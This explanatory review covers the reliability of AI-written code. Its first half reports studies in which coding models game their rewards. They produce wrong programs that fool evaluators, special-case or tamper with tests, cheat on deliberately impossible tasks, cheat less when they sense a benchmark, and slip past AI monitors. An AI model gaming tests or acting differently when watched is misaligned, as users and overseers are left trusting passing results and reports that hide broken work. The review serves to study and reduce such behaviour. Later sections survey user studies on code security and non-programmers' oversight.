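Examples from the study suggest how this happened. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the original model's program, also wrong, passed 58.3%.

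The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer small, separate functions. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for. In one puzzle, the program must decide whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give everyone in a line the right change. The original model's program looked up the customers before the current one without checking that they existed, and an evaluator noticed. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious mistake and passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

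### How far the result carries

The 18.3-point rise in accepted wrong programs is not an estimate for commercial models. The experiment's design arguably produced the result, because Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing simple tests and then had people judge its programs with simple tests. No careful developer would train a coding model on only the two easiest tests per problem.

The objection is only partly right, because the reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The full APPS suite's correlation with those verdicts was only 0.49. The model also kept its advantage on new tests of the same simple kind, which the evaluators wrote themselves and the model never saw in training.

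The weak reward seems to have been the cause. In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing all the APPS tests. It wrote more correct programs, and the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose much less. They checked this on 160 of the 250 problems.

The "correct" label is also imperfect, because it only means that a program passed a larger test suite. Some programs that passed all 34 or so tests were probably wrong, as studies that re-graded benchmarks with harder tests suggest. An evaluator who found a real fault in such a program would be counted as mistaken. The share of wrong programs accepted is more reliable, because each of those programs had failed at least one test. It would be misleading only if that test was faulty.

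The sample was also small, with only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more errors after the training, and the increase barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). All ten could program, so the study does not show how people who cannot read code would have done.

### How often models exploit their tests

Newer models can work on whole projects and often have access to the tests. This makes special-casing possible: writing code that gives the right answers only on the tested inputs. A leap-year function tested on 2023, 2024 and 2000 could pass by storing those three answers and containing no rule for any other year.

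It is not always clear whether a coding agent deliberately fits its code to the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "visible-test overfitting" among the ways coding agents exploit their rewards. In one case, an agent working on a date library noticed that the tests used the default settings and shaped its logic around them. The agent may have treated the tests as clues about what the developers wanted, but its code could still fail with other settings.

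Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed most of this ambiguity by changing the tests in existing benchmark tasks to contradict the task descriptions, so that no honest solution could pass. For example, a description might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. Zhong and colleagues told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflicted, and they counted any pass as cheating.

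GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks when one expected answer in each task's tests was changed, but on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles changed in the same way. In another version, the tests required two different answers to the same question, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the SWE-bench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

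These rates do not apply to ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. A few passes may also result from misunderstandings, since a model can take an odd test as a correction to a vague description. But a model that cheats on half of a set of impossible tasks may also cheat when it cannot solve a task that has an honest solution, and the user would see the tests pass just as they would for a correct program.

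Developers have since reported lower rates of cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Instructing the models not to cheat lowered the rates to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports how often the model cheated during training. On a large group of coding tasks, cheating earned the model a reward in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were much more common. On tasks shared by several recent models, an AI judge flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, and the new model had the lowest rate. "Cheating" here means looking outside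 the task's own materials for answers, reference solutions or hidden tests, so the figures exclude code that only special-cases the tests a model has been given.

OpenAI reports a related improvement in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. When a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This measures whether a model stays within its permitted scope, not whether it writes code that games the tests. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

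Some models may also behave better when there are signs that their behavior is being measured. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment from November that used tasks with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On one task, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and one task is weak evidence for a general claim. If the effect is real, published cheating rates could be lower than those in everyday use.

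### What reduces exploitation

Zhong and colleagues also tested several remedies on their impossible tasks. In the table, "puzzles" are short programming problems and "projects" are SWE-bench tasks, both with contradictory tests.

| Remedy | Model and tasks | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions to stop and report faulty tests | GPT-5, puzzles | 92% | 1% |
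| The same | GPT-5, projects | 66% | 54% |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.1, projects | 55% | 50% |
| A way to end the task and call for a human | GPT-5, projects | 54% | 9% |
| The same | o3, projects | 49% | 12% |

The wording of the prompt greatly affected cheating on the puzzles but had only a modest effect on real projects. On those projects, giving OpenAI's models an option to stop reduced cheating much more than changing the wording did, though it did little for Claude Opus 4.1. The models in the main experiments had to keep submitting solutions after a failure, which probably encouraged cheating. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised honest passes on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

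Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access prevented tampering, which was the main way Claude Opus 4.1 cheated, but it did not prevent special-casing.

An AI model can also review the work for cheating. Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42% to 65% on projects. Some of the code they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as supporting older versions of a program.

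Developers can also repair training tasks. After finding that some of its computer-use training had rewarded models for cheating, Anthropic audited all the tasks of that kind. About half encouraged cheating or made it easy, and the company withdrew them from future training until it could improve them. It had originally checked the tasks with older, weaker models, which missed some of the ways to cheat.

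Showing a model better tests seems to do little to help it write correct programs. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small models three example tests with each of 180 tasks. The strongest sets of tests detected 30.3 percentage points more of the faulty programs than the weakest, but the models wrote correct programs about equally often with either.

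Liang and colleagues also tried descriptions that leave a choice open. "Remove duplicates from a list", for example, does not specify whether to keep the original order or sort the result. They wrote two sets of tests with the same inputs, one for each reading, and checked whether a model followed the right rule on new inputs both times. The success rate ranged from 11% to 66%, but the two best models always succeeded when the description stated the rule in words. These models wrote their programs without running the tests, so an agent that can revise its code might do better. Still, the result favors stating a rule in words as well as testing it, and saving the strongest tests to check the finished program.

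### Keeping the best of many attempts

Even without training the model, a developer can select for programs that pass tests. In best-of-*n* selection, a model writes *n* programs and an automatic check picks the best one. This works well if the check is good, but writing more programs also creates more chances for a wrong one to pass.

Choosing a program because it passes the tests is riskiest on hard problems. Suppose that a model solves a problem correctly in 1% of independent attempts and that 10% of its wrong programs pass. A single attempt fails the tests 89% of the time, which alerts the user to the error. With 50 attempts, at least one program almost always passes, so the user rarely gets that warning, but a passing program has only a 9% chance of being correct.

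In Kadam's October 2026 review, correctness on hidden tests fell for two of Google's Gemma models as best-of-*n* drew more samples. The ranking used warnings from a static analysis tool as well as test results, so the loss may come partly from preferring tidy code to correct code. A method that repeatedly revised code to reduce such warnings lowered HumanEval+ scores by up to 9.94 points, even though it also required the code to pass visible tests.

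The size of these losses may be specific to that benchmark. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training ended, none of the techniques changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Kadam suspects that HumanEval+ problems were in the models' training data. Best-of-*n* also did as well as or better than most of the alternatives on other measures of quality, so the finding supports checking selected programs with fresh tests rather than abandoning selection.

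Larger programs leave more room for error. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and use them to revise their code. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping separately, while a hidden test uses both in one query. The task description required the features to work together, and a reference program passed both sets of tests.

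Nearly all the agents' programs did very well on the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organized its attempts. When the reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. On some tasks where it had more than 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed all the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps.

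More attempts did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst-case gap grew. Always keeping the version with the best visible score produced the largest gap for OpenAI's agent Codex, but not for the open-source agent OpenCode.

SpecBench's term for the whole gap, "reward hacking", is too broad. It fits the agent that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But an agent that builds each feature properly and never gets them to work together may just have done incomplete work. Someone who sees only the visible tests can't tell these two cases apart.

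### When one model writes the code and its tests

Tests can also mislead without any pressure to pass them, if they share the program's mistakes. Suppose a model treats every fourth year as a leap year, and writes both the divide-by-4 function and a test that expects "true" for 1900. The function passes this test, which a correct function would fail.

Shared mistakes, like optimization, lower the chance that a passing program is correct. In the earlier example, 700 of the 1,000 programs are wrong. If half of the wrong ones come from a misunderstanding that the tests repeat, all 350 of those pass. If the tests also pass 10% of the other 350, there are 385 false passes in total, and the chance that a passing program is correct falls from 81% to 44%.

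Errors in a program can spread to the tests that a model writes for it. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 11 models to write tests from a task description and a program, which was sometimes wrong. On HumanEval problems, about 80% of the tests were accurate when the program was correct, but only 57% when it was incorrect. On APPS problems, tests written from a correct program detected about 40% of bugs, compared with 20% for tests written from an incorrect one. The models are now old, so the exact rates may have changed. The errors probably arise because a model that reads a program may write tests for what the code does instead of what it should do.

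Hiding the program from the model that writes the tests prevents the program from influencing them, but a model that writes both can still misread the description the same way each time. Using a different model for the tests may help, though probably less than if the two models' errors were fully independent, because programs written by different models tend to fail on the same inputs, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

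Tests written by the same model are still better than none. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had a model write many programs and tests for each HumanEval problem, then chose a program from a large group that passed the same tests. This raised the share of problems solved by the chosen program from 47.0% to 65.8%, as measured by the benchmark's own tests. The method works when the model's mistakes vary between attempts, because wrong programs then behave differently from one another. It cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

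A person who knows the subject can break the link without reading code by supplying a few expected answers from another source. For the leap-year function, an almanac's entry for 1900 would be enough.

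## Experiments on the security of code written with an assistant

Security benchmarks score what a model writes alone, but developers edit, reject and rewrite its suggestions before they use the code. *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026) looks back at one early experiment and explains that measuring an assistant's effect on the finished program requires people writing code, a task where security matters, and a control group.

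Several teams have run experiments since 2022 on the security of code written with an assistant. The best-known one found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. Later experiments have mostly failed to confirm either finding.

### Five tasks with and without an assistant

In 2022, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues studied 47 people for *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023). Two-thirds were undergraduates, and most of the rest were graduate students or professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 14 to work without it. Everyone had up to two hours to work on the programming problems and could search the web and run their code. The researchers told them the problems were "security-related".

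Two raters judged each answer's correctness and security. The table leaves out answers that they considered partly secure or could not rate.

| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files only from one directory | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
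| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Turn a number into text, in C | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

On the encryption task, people with the assistant were more likely to use a trivial cipher, such as one that swaps each letter for another, and less likely to include a check that reveals tampering. A program with either fault still works, because decryption returns the original text.

A digital signature lets a recipient confirm who sent a message. The assistant often used signing libraries whose own documentation warned that they were insecure. The usual flaw was a poor source of random numbers. One of the 33 people with the assistant wrote a fully secure answer, compared with three of the 14 without it. Part of this gap comes from answers the raters could not judge, which made up 36% of the assistant group's answers and 14% of the control group's.

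The directory task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside `/safedir`. The assistant's code typically checked whether the path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../secrets.txt` passes this check but leads outside the directory, because the two dots mean "go up one level". A symbolic link, a file that points to another location, can also lead outside. A functional test that opens an ordinary file in `/safedir` would not reveal either problem.

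Perry and colleagues report that 36% of the assistant group left their code open to SQL injection in the database task, compared with 7% of the control group. But their results table lists 21% of the control group's answers as insecure, which they define for this task as open to SQL injection. The difference between the groups is statistically significant if one of the control group's 14 answers was vulnerable (*p* = 0.041), but not if three were (*p* of about 0.3).

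In the C task, which was to add commas to a number so that 7000000 becomes "7,000,000", people with the assistant wrote slightly more secure answers but were more likely to make errors with numbers too large to store. The assistant often replied in a language other than C, and nobody copied its output directly.

### Insecure answers that passed their authors' tests

Some participants submitted vulnerable code even after testing it. On the signing task, the assistant gave Participant 1008 code that was missing a line to load a library. The participant noticed the omission from an error message, fixed it, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the answer. Perry and colleagues call this answer insecure, although no signing answer in their table is rated below "partly secure".

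The participant's tests checked for correctness, and a program can produce valid signatures even if its random numbers are predictable. An attacker who can predict those numbers may be able to work out the signing key.

On the C task, Participant 1045 first got JavaScript from the assistant, then C code that left out the commas, and finally a version that looked right. The participant's tests missed three faults. The program reserved too little memory to hold the character that marks the end of the text, mishandled some large numbers, and ignored error codes from the functions it called. A program can write slightly past its reserved memory with no visible effect during a test.

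In Perry and colleagues' study, participant 1040 put off testing, saying "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". The researchers worry that assistants shift the work from writing code to testing it, which is a problem if developers are not skilled at testing for vulnerabilities.

### Small groups and many comparisons

The control group had 14 people, so each person accounts for about 7 percentage points. If one of the three people who gave a secure answer to the signing task had made the usual mistake, the *p*-value for that task would have risen from 0.039 to about 0.15. With groups of 33 and 14, a difference must be at least roughly 40 percentage points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

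Perry and colleagues compared the groups with chi-squared tests, which are unreliable when the expected counts are very small. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such data, gives a *p*-value of about 0.02 for insecure encryption, but about 0.07 for secure signing and for injection flaws, even with the lower figure of 7% for the control group.

The researchers also ran a regression for each task, adjusting for security classes, student status and programming experience. If the assistant had no effect and the five tests were independent, at least one *p*-value would still fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance about 23% of the time. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction allows for this by ranking the *p*-values and setting stricter limits for the smaller ones: 0.01 for the smallest of the five, 0.02 for the next, and so on.

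| Task | *p*-value for the assistant's effect | Limit after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Signing | 0.166 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.254 | 0.03 |
| Database | 0.279 | 0.04 |
| Directory | 0.562 | 0.05 |

None of the five effects meets its threshold for statistical significance. When all the tasks are pooled, the odds of a secure answer are about half as high with the assistant as without it (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.28 to 1.02), and the *p*-value is 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The interval may be too narrow, because five answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of five people.

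Across the five tasks, 19% of the assistant group's answers were fully secure, compared with 31% of the control group's, and the assistant group did worse on four tasks. The experiment is suggestive evidence of harm from one assistant in 2022, and a result that narrowly misses significance is not evidence that the assistant was harmless. But the paper's statement that the assistant's users wrote "significantly less secure code" is too strong.

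### Experiments that found little or no harm

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to complete 11 functions of a shopping-list program in C. Half received suggestions from a Codex model less powerful than the one Perry and colleagues used. Three of the researchers then read the code together and recorded its security flaws.

The researchers used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are tolerable. Their starting assumption was that the assistant raises the number of severe flaws per line of code by more than 10%, and they tested whether the data ruled this out. The data did so for functions that compiled, meaning that the computer could translate them into a runnable form (*p* = 0.04). For functions that also passed the unit tests, the data narrowly failed to rule it out (*p* = 0.06), even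 though the assisted group averaged 22% fewer severe flaws per line. The researchers chose the 10% margin themselves because there is no accepted standard for code security.

Their conclusion also depends on counting flaws per line. People with the assistant wrote more code, and they averaged 2.24 severe flaws per function that passed its tests, slightly more than the control group's 2.14. This difference is too small to suggest much harm. More strikingly, functions that passed their tests had an average of over two severe flaws each in both groups.

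One student accepted a suggestion for a function that writes a list item as text. The function passed the basic tests, but a long item name would make it write past the end of its reserved memory. The maximum length was at the top of the file the students were editing.

The assistant's suggestions accounted for 36% of the flaws in the assisted group's code, and code the students wrote themselves accounted for 63%. The students wrote about 60% of the code, so the two sources produced flaws at about the same rate. The researchers traced one memory error in 24 students' files and found that it first appeared in the assistant's suggestions in 17 of them.

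Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, had 25 people, nearly all students, solve one C problem with GitHub Copilot and another without it. They scored each program's security as the percentage of flaws it avoided from a list of possible ones. On the easier problem, a sign-in function, the median score was 81.82 both with and without Copilot. On the harder problem, processing a file of transactions, the median was 54.17 with Copilot and 41.67 without it.

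Asare and colleagues describe this as a benefit on harder problems, but the difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.36). They suggest that people who struggle with a problem stop thinking about security, while Copilot's suggestions are not affected by that pressure. With so few participants, chance could explain the difference equally well.

Passing more thorough functional tests did not guarantee security in this experiment either. Ten of the transaction programs passed both the basic tests and a hidden set with edge cases. Their security scores ranged from 33 to 92, and each had at least one of the listed flaws.

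Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with more recent tools in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They paid 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build a small website with user accounts. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. They told everyone to pay attention to security and scored the 138 working programs from 0 to 5, with a point for each common weakness avoided.

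The average was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not significant (*p* = 0.077), but they suggest a benefit. The clearest improvement was in password storage, which was insecure in 40% of programs written without AI and in fewer than 21% of those written with either version of Gemini. Gemini made almost no difference to how often programs had a flaw that lets another website trigger actions on a user's behalf. Over 90% of programs in every group had this flaw.

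### Professionals with and without Copilot

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment with 44 professional developers. Each completed one Java task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. The researchers varied the order and which task each person did with Copilot, so that 22 people did each task with it and 22 without. They told participants that they would assess the code for both function and security.

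One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone produced a working program, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. The other task was to let a desktop program count unread Gmail messages using OAuth, a system that lets a program access an account without needing its password. With Copilot, 20 of 22 people got this to work, compared with 10 of 22 without, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23.

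None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, nobody checked that the server's certificate, its proof of identity, matched the name of the intended server, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could impersonate the server. All the programs still worked because the test server was genuine. Eighteen people with Copilot and 19 without it also used an outdated security standard or failed to specify one.

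Copilot had no significant effect on these security mistakes, but it could still increase the number of insecure programs that people use by helping more people write programs that work. On the OAuth task, the rate of security mistakes was the same with and without Copilot, but twice as many people with Copilot finished with a program that worked and was insecure. Without Copilot, many of them would have had no working program to deploy.

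### Why the results differ

| Study | Assistant | Participants | Task | Security result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Codex | 47, mostly students | Five short tasks in three languages | Fewer secure answers on four tasks; pooled *p* = 0.056 |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Less powerful Codex model | 58 students | One program in C | At most about 10% more severe flaws per line |
| Asare and colleagues | Copilot | 25, mostly students | Two problems in C | No significant difference |
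| Jost and colleagues | Gemini, free or paid | 159, mostly freelancers | Website with accounts | No significant difference, slightly better with AI |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot with GPT-4o | 44 professionals | Two security tasks in Java | No fully secure program, with or without AI |

Differences between the models cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the less powerful Codex model appeared to do less harm than the stronger one. Progress in models since Codex may explain why Gemini users did better than people without AI at storing passwords, while Codex users did worse at encryption. But the two experiments also differed in their tasks and participants.

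The difference in tasks probably matters more. Perry and colleagues found the clearest signs of harm where the assistant chose a cipher or a library, or built a database command. The other study's shopping-list program involved few such choices. Neither team found clear harm in C, so their results conflict less than their headline findings suggest.

The participants in the three earlier experiments were mainly students. Students may lack the experience to question a bad suggestion, and Jost and colleagues found that developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. But experience did not protect the professionals in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment from insecure answers.

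The way a study measures security can hide an effect or create a false one. If every program has at least one flaw, the share of fully secure programs cannot fall any further, so Mousavi and colleagues could have detected additional harm only in the counts of particular mistakes. Scoring only working programs could make an assistant look worse for security than it is. If the assistant helps weaker programmers finish, their programs enter the comparison, while similar programmers in the control group drop out because their programs don't work.

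In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, Egli and Balebako (2026) propose rules for fairer comparisons. Researchers should give people and models the same instructions, run the resulting code in the same environment, and check that it works before assessing its security. They should also compare models with people of a suitable level of experience.

Egli and Balebako tested their method by having five models attempt each of 13 exercises 60 times. Only 2,615 of the 3,900 planned samples produced a correct answer, so researchers need to collect many more programs than they expect to analyze. The choice of exercise affected correctness more than the choice of model did. The human solutions used for comparison all worked, and most were top-ranked entries from a programming contest, so they did not represent ordinary programmers. Egli and Balebako also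 conclude that earlier studies' samples were probably too small.

These experiments do not establish that assistants make people's code less secure. The evidence for harm comes mainly from one small experiment with an obsolete model, and the evidence from the largest leans the other way. Small effects in either direction remain possible. None of the five experiments tested the coding agents of late 2026, which write much more of a program and leave the developer less to edit.

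### Are people with an assistant overconfident?

After each task, Perry and colleagues asked participants how secure they thought their answer was. The average rating was higher in the assistant group on all five tasks, even though that group wrote fewer secure answers on four of them.

Within the assistant group, people who gave insecure answers reported more trust in the assistant's ability to write secure code than people who gave secure answers. Their trust ratings averaged 4.0 on the directory task, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers. On the signing task, the averages were 3.53 and 1.0. These differences are large, but only four people with the assistant gave a secure answer on the directory task, and only one did on the signing task.

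The link between trust and insecure answers does not show that trust caused the mistakes, because people who know more about security may both distrust the assistant and write better code. On the encryption task, participants with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 22% for those without it.

Asare and colleagues found that Copilot users were more confident in the security of their answers to the harder problem. Those answers also scored slightly higher on security, so the extra confidence may have been justified.

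Mousavi and colleagues provide the best test of the claim, because each professional worked both with and without the assistant. In each condition, 31 of the 44 people agreed that they had solved the task securely, and all of them were wrong. Three people said that their code was insecure when they used Copilot, compared with eight without it, but the researchers found no significant effect on these self-assessments.

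There is good evidence that developers overestimate the security of the code they write, with or without an assistant. It is uncertain whether the assistant makes this worse. The ratings from Perry and colleagues suggest that it did in 2022, but the later experiment with professionals did not confirm this.

### Developers seldom ask for security

Code written with an assistant may be insecure partly because people ask for working code and do not mention security. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched 14 of them program with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, although the interview had just covered it. Only two caught security problems that the task description had not pointed out.

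One engineer noticed that a program for updating user profiles took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by entering that person's ID. The other engineer asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it raised one the engineer had not considered.

In another task, a program saved every uploaded file under the same temporary name, so two people uploading at once could receive each other's files. Someone testing the program alone would see every upload succeed.

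Bappy and colleagues had no group working without AI, so they cannot show that the assistant caused these oversights. The sample was also small, and people may be less careful in a research session than at work. One engineer who called testing "the main thing" for AI-written code was satisfied with his result in the session but said he would not have been in his job.

*The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers store passwords with AI assistants and found that explicit security instructions could lead to secure results. After their own experiment, Mousavi and colleagues returned to the saved Copilot conversations and asked for a review based on security best practices. On the connection task, Copilot corrected the outdated or missing security standard in 13 of 14 programs but added the missing check of the server's name in only 42%.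 On the OAuth task, it gave some advice about storing secrets but did not mention three of the other flaws.

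## Experiments with people who cannot read the code

The people who judged programs for Wen and colleagues and the participants in the experiments on coding assistants could all program. Someone who cannot read code has to judge a program by its behavior or by what an AI says about it. Experiments suggest that such people often miss flaws when they have to search for them, but do much better when they only have to pick the right output for a small example.

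### Errors and confidence in spreadsheets

Researchers have studied spreadsheet users since the 1980s. These users write formulas, see the results immediately and judge whether the numbers look right. They can read their own formulas, unlike someone who has an AI build an app. But many have little or no programming experience, and they usually work without a written specification (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004, *Software Engineering for End-User Programmers*).

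Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, averaged 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, and found that about 3.9% of the cells were wrong. Professional programmers did not do much better, making errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines across four large collections of industry data.

A small error rate per cell adds up because formulas use one another's results. If a final figure depends on 25 cells, and each has an independent 3.9% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.961^25, or about 63%. With 100 cells, it is 98%. In experiments summarized in *What We Know; What We Think* (2008), most spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells, yet 51% of the spreadsheets contained errors. Inspections lasting several days per spreadsheet found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets in real use. That figure may not represent spreadsheets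 in general, because commercial auditing firms did most of the inspections and their clients' spreadsheets are not a random sample.

People who build spreadsheets rarely expect this many errors. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2008) had 35 business students who had taken a spreadsheet course work alone on a two-year income forecast for a company. On average, they estimated an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked who thought they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet, well over half raised their hands.

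Building a spreadsheet also seems to make people more confident in it. In a second experiment, with 55 students, the students' average estimate of the chance of an error fell from 49% before they started to 38% after they finished. Panko suggests that people who find and fix some errors come to trust their ability to catch them.

Of these students, 28 had been warned that 80% of earlier students had made errors on one of the two tasks and 40% on the other. Seven of them got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the 27 students who had not been warned. The warning may have helped, but the evidence is weak, since the test Panko used gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.08.

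Checking finished spreadsheets is also difficult. Panko reports that across nine experiments with over 1,000 people in total, inspectors found an average of 60% of the errors. Missing items are especially easy to overlook, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

### A testing aid for spreadsheet users

Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and their colleagues tried to make spreadsheet testing easier for people who know nothing about testing. Their method, "What You See Is What You Test", uses colored borders to show how thoroughly a user has tested each formula.

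*Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) explains the WYSIWYT method with a spreadsheet for ordering pens and paper clips. Every cell with an untested formula starts with a red border. One cell shows whether the order is within budget, and a user who thinks this value is correct ticks a box. The cell's border then turns only partly blue, because its formula has two branches, one for each outcome of a condition, and the current numbers used only one. Cells that contributed to the result also become bluer. If the user later changes a formula, the affected cells lose some of their blue.

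A user who cannot think of numbers that reach the other branch can press a "Help Me Test" button, which tries to find some. In a study listed in Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*, six people with this button did much better at changing a spreadsheet than six without it. Those with the button tended to try their own numbers first and use it when they got stuck.

Cook and colleagues report that the colored borders helped people test more thoroughly and make more correct changes in two controlled experiments, mostly with business students. In another experiment, people who also had rules for the range of values allowed in some cells found more bugs, and did so faster. Users of these aids were also more realistic about whether their spreadsheets contained errors. The article does not give the size of these effects.

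The method relies on the user to judge which values are correct, so if a user ticks a wrong value, the border turns blue just as it would for a right one. Ruthruff and Burnett (2005), in *Six Challenges in Supporting End-User Debugging*, report that 4.3% of users' verdicts were mistaken in one study and nearly 25% in another. Even in the study with the lower rate, the mistakes affected the debugging success of 60% of the participants.

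### Marketing staff judge an AI's data analysis

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied people who left both the method and the code to an AI, unlike spreadsheet users, who chose their own formulas. The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and used marketing data at least monthly, but none had worked as a programmer or data scientist.

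The participants reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary television company. The AI model Llama 3.1 70B had written code for each analysis, revised it until it ran without an error, and then explained its methods and results in ordinary language. Virk and Liu checked the explanations against the code and corrected them where necessary. Participants saw the explanations and results but not the code, and could not run the program.

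The experiment gave people strong reasons to be skeptical. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before they listed its shortcomings. They earned $8, and the three who did best received another $6.

Even so, participants did not find any flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays and other seasonal effects, though spotting this takes marketing knowledge rather than technical skill. Nobody objected when the AI, asked to maximize sales, considered only levels of spending that the company had already tried.

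Participants noticed the AI's errors more often than its omissions. Some also raised mistaken objections. One real-estate manager, for example, thought the AI should have used more of the data for testing its model than for training it. But participants could still find flaws involving technical material, which made up 72.2% of the flaws they found. This percentage doesn't show how many of the technical flaws present they caught.

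In one task, the AI had to calculate how far sales would rise above average at the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tested only $1,000. The code ran and produced a figure, but it did not check whether another price, such as $900 or $1,100, would have been better. Five of the ten participants noticed this.

Virk and Liu then tried clearer explanations with 18 new participants. Each person saw every analysis broken into separate steps, and half of the analyses also listed two alternative methods for each step. Nine people saw each version of each task.

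| How the AI's pricing analysis was presented | Participants who noticed the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Separate steps seem to have made the single price easier to notice, but the groups were too small to be sure. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.14 for 8 of 9 against 5 of 10, and about 0.13 for 8 of 9 against 4 of 9. The second survey also used newly generated AI answers, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the first.

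People who saw the alternatives found fewer flaws on three tasks, including the pricing one, and more on four others. The extra flaws were usually unrelated to the alternatives, many of which were too technical for the participants to evaluate. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing other options may have encouraged people to think harder in general.

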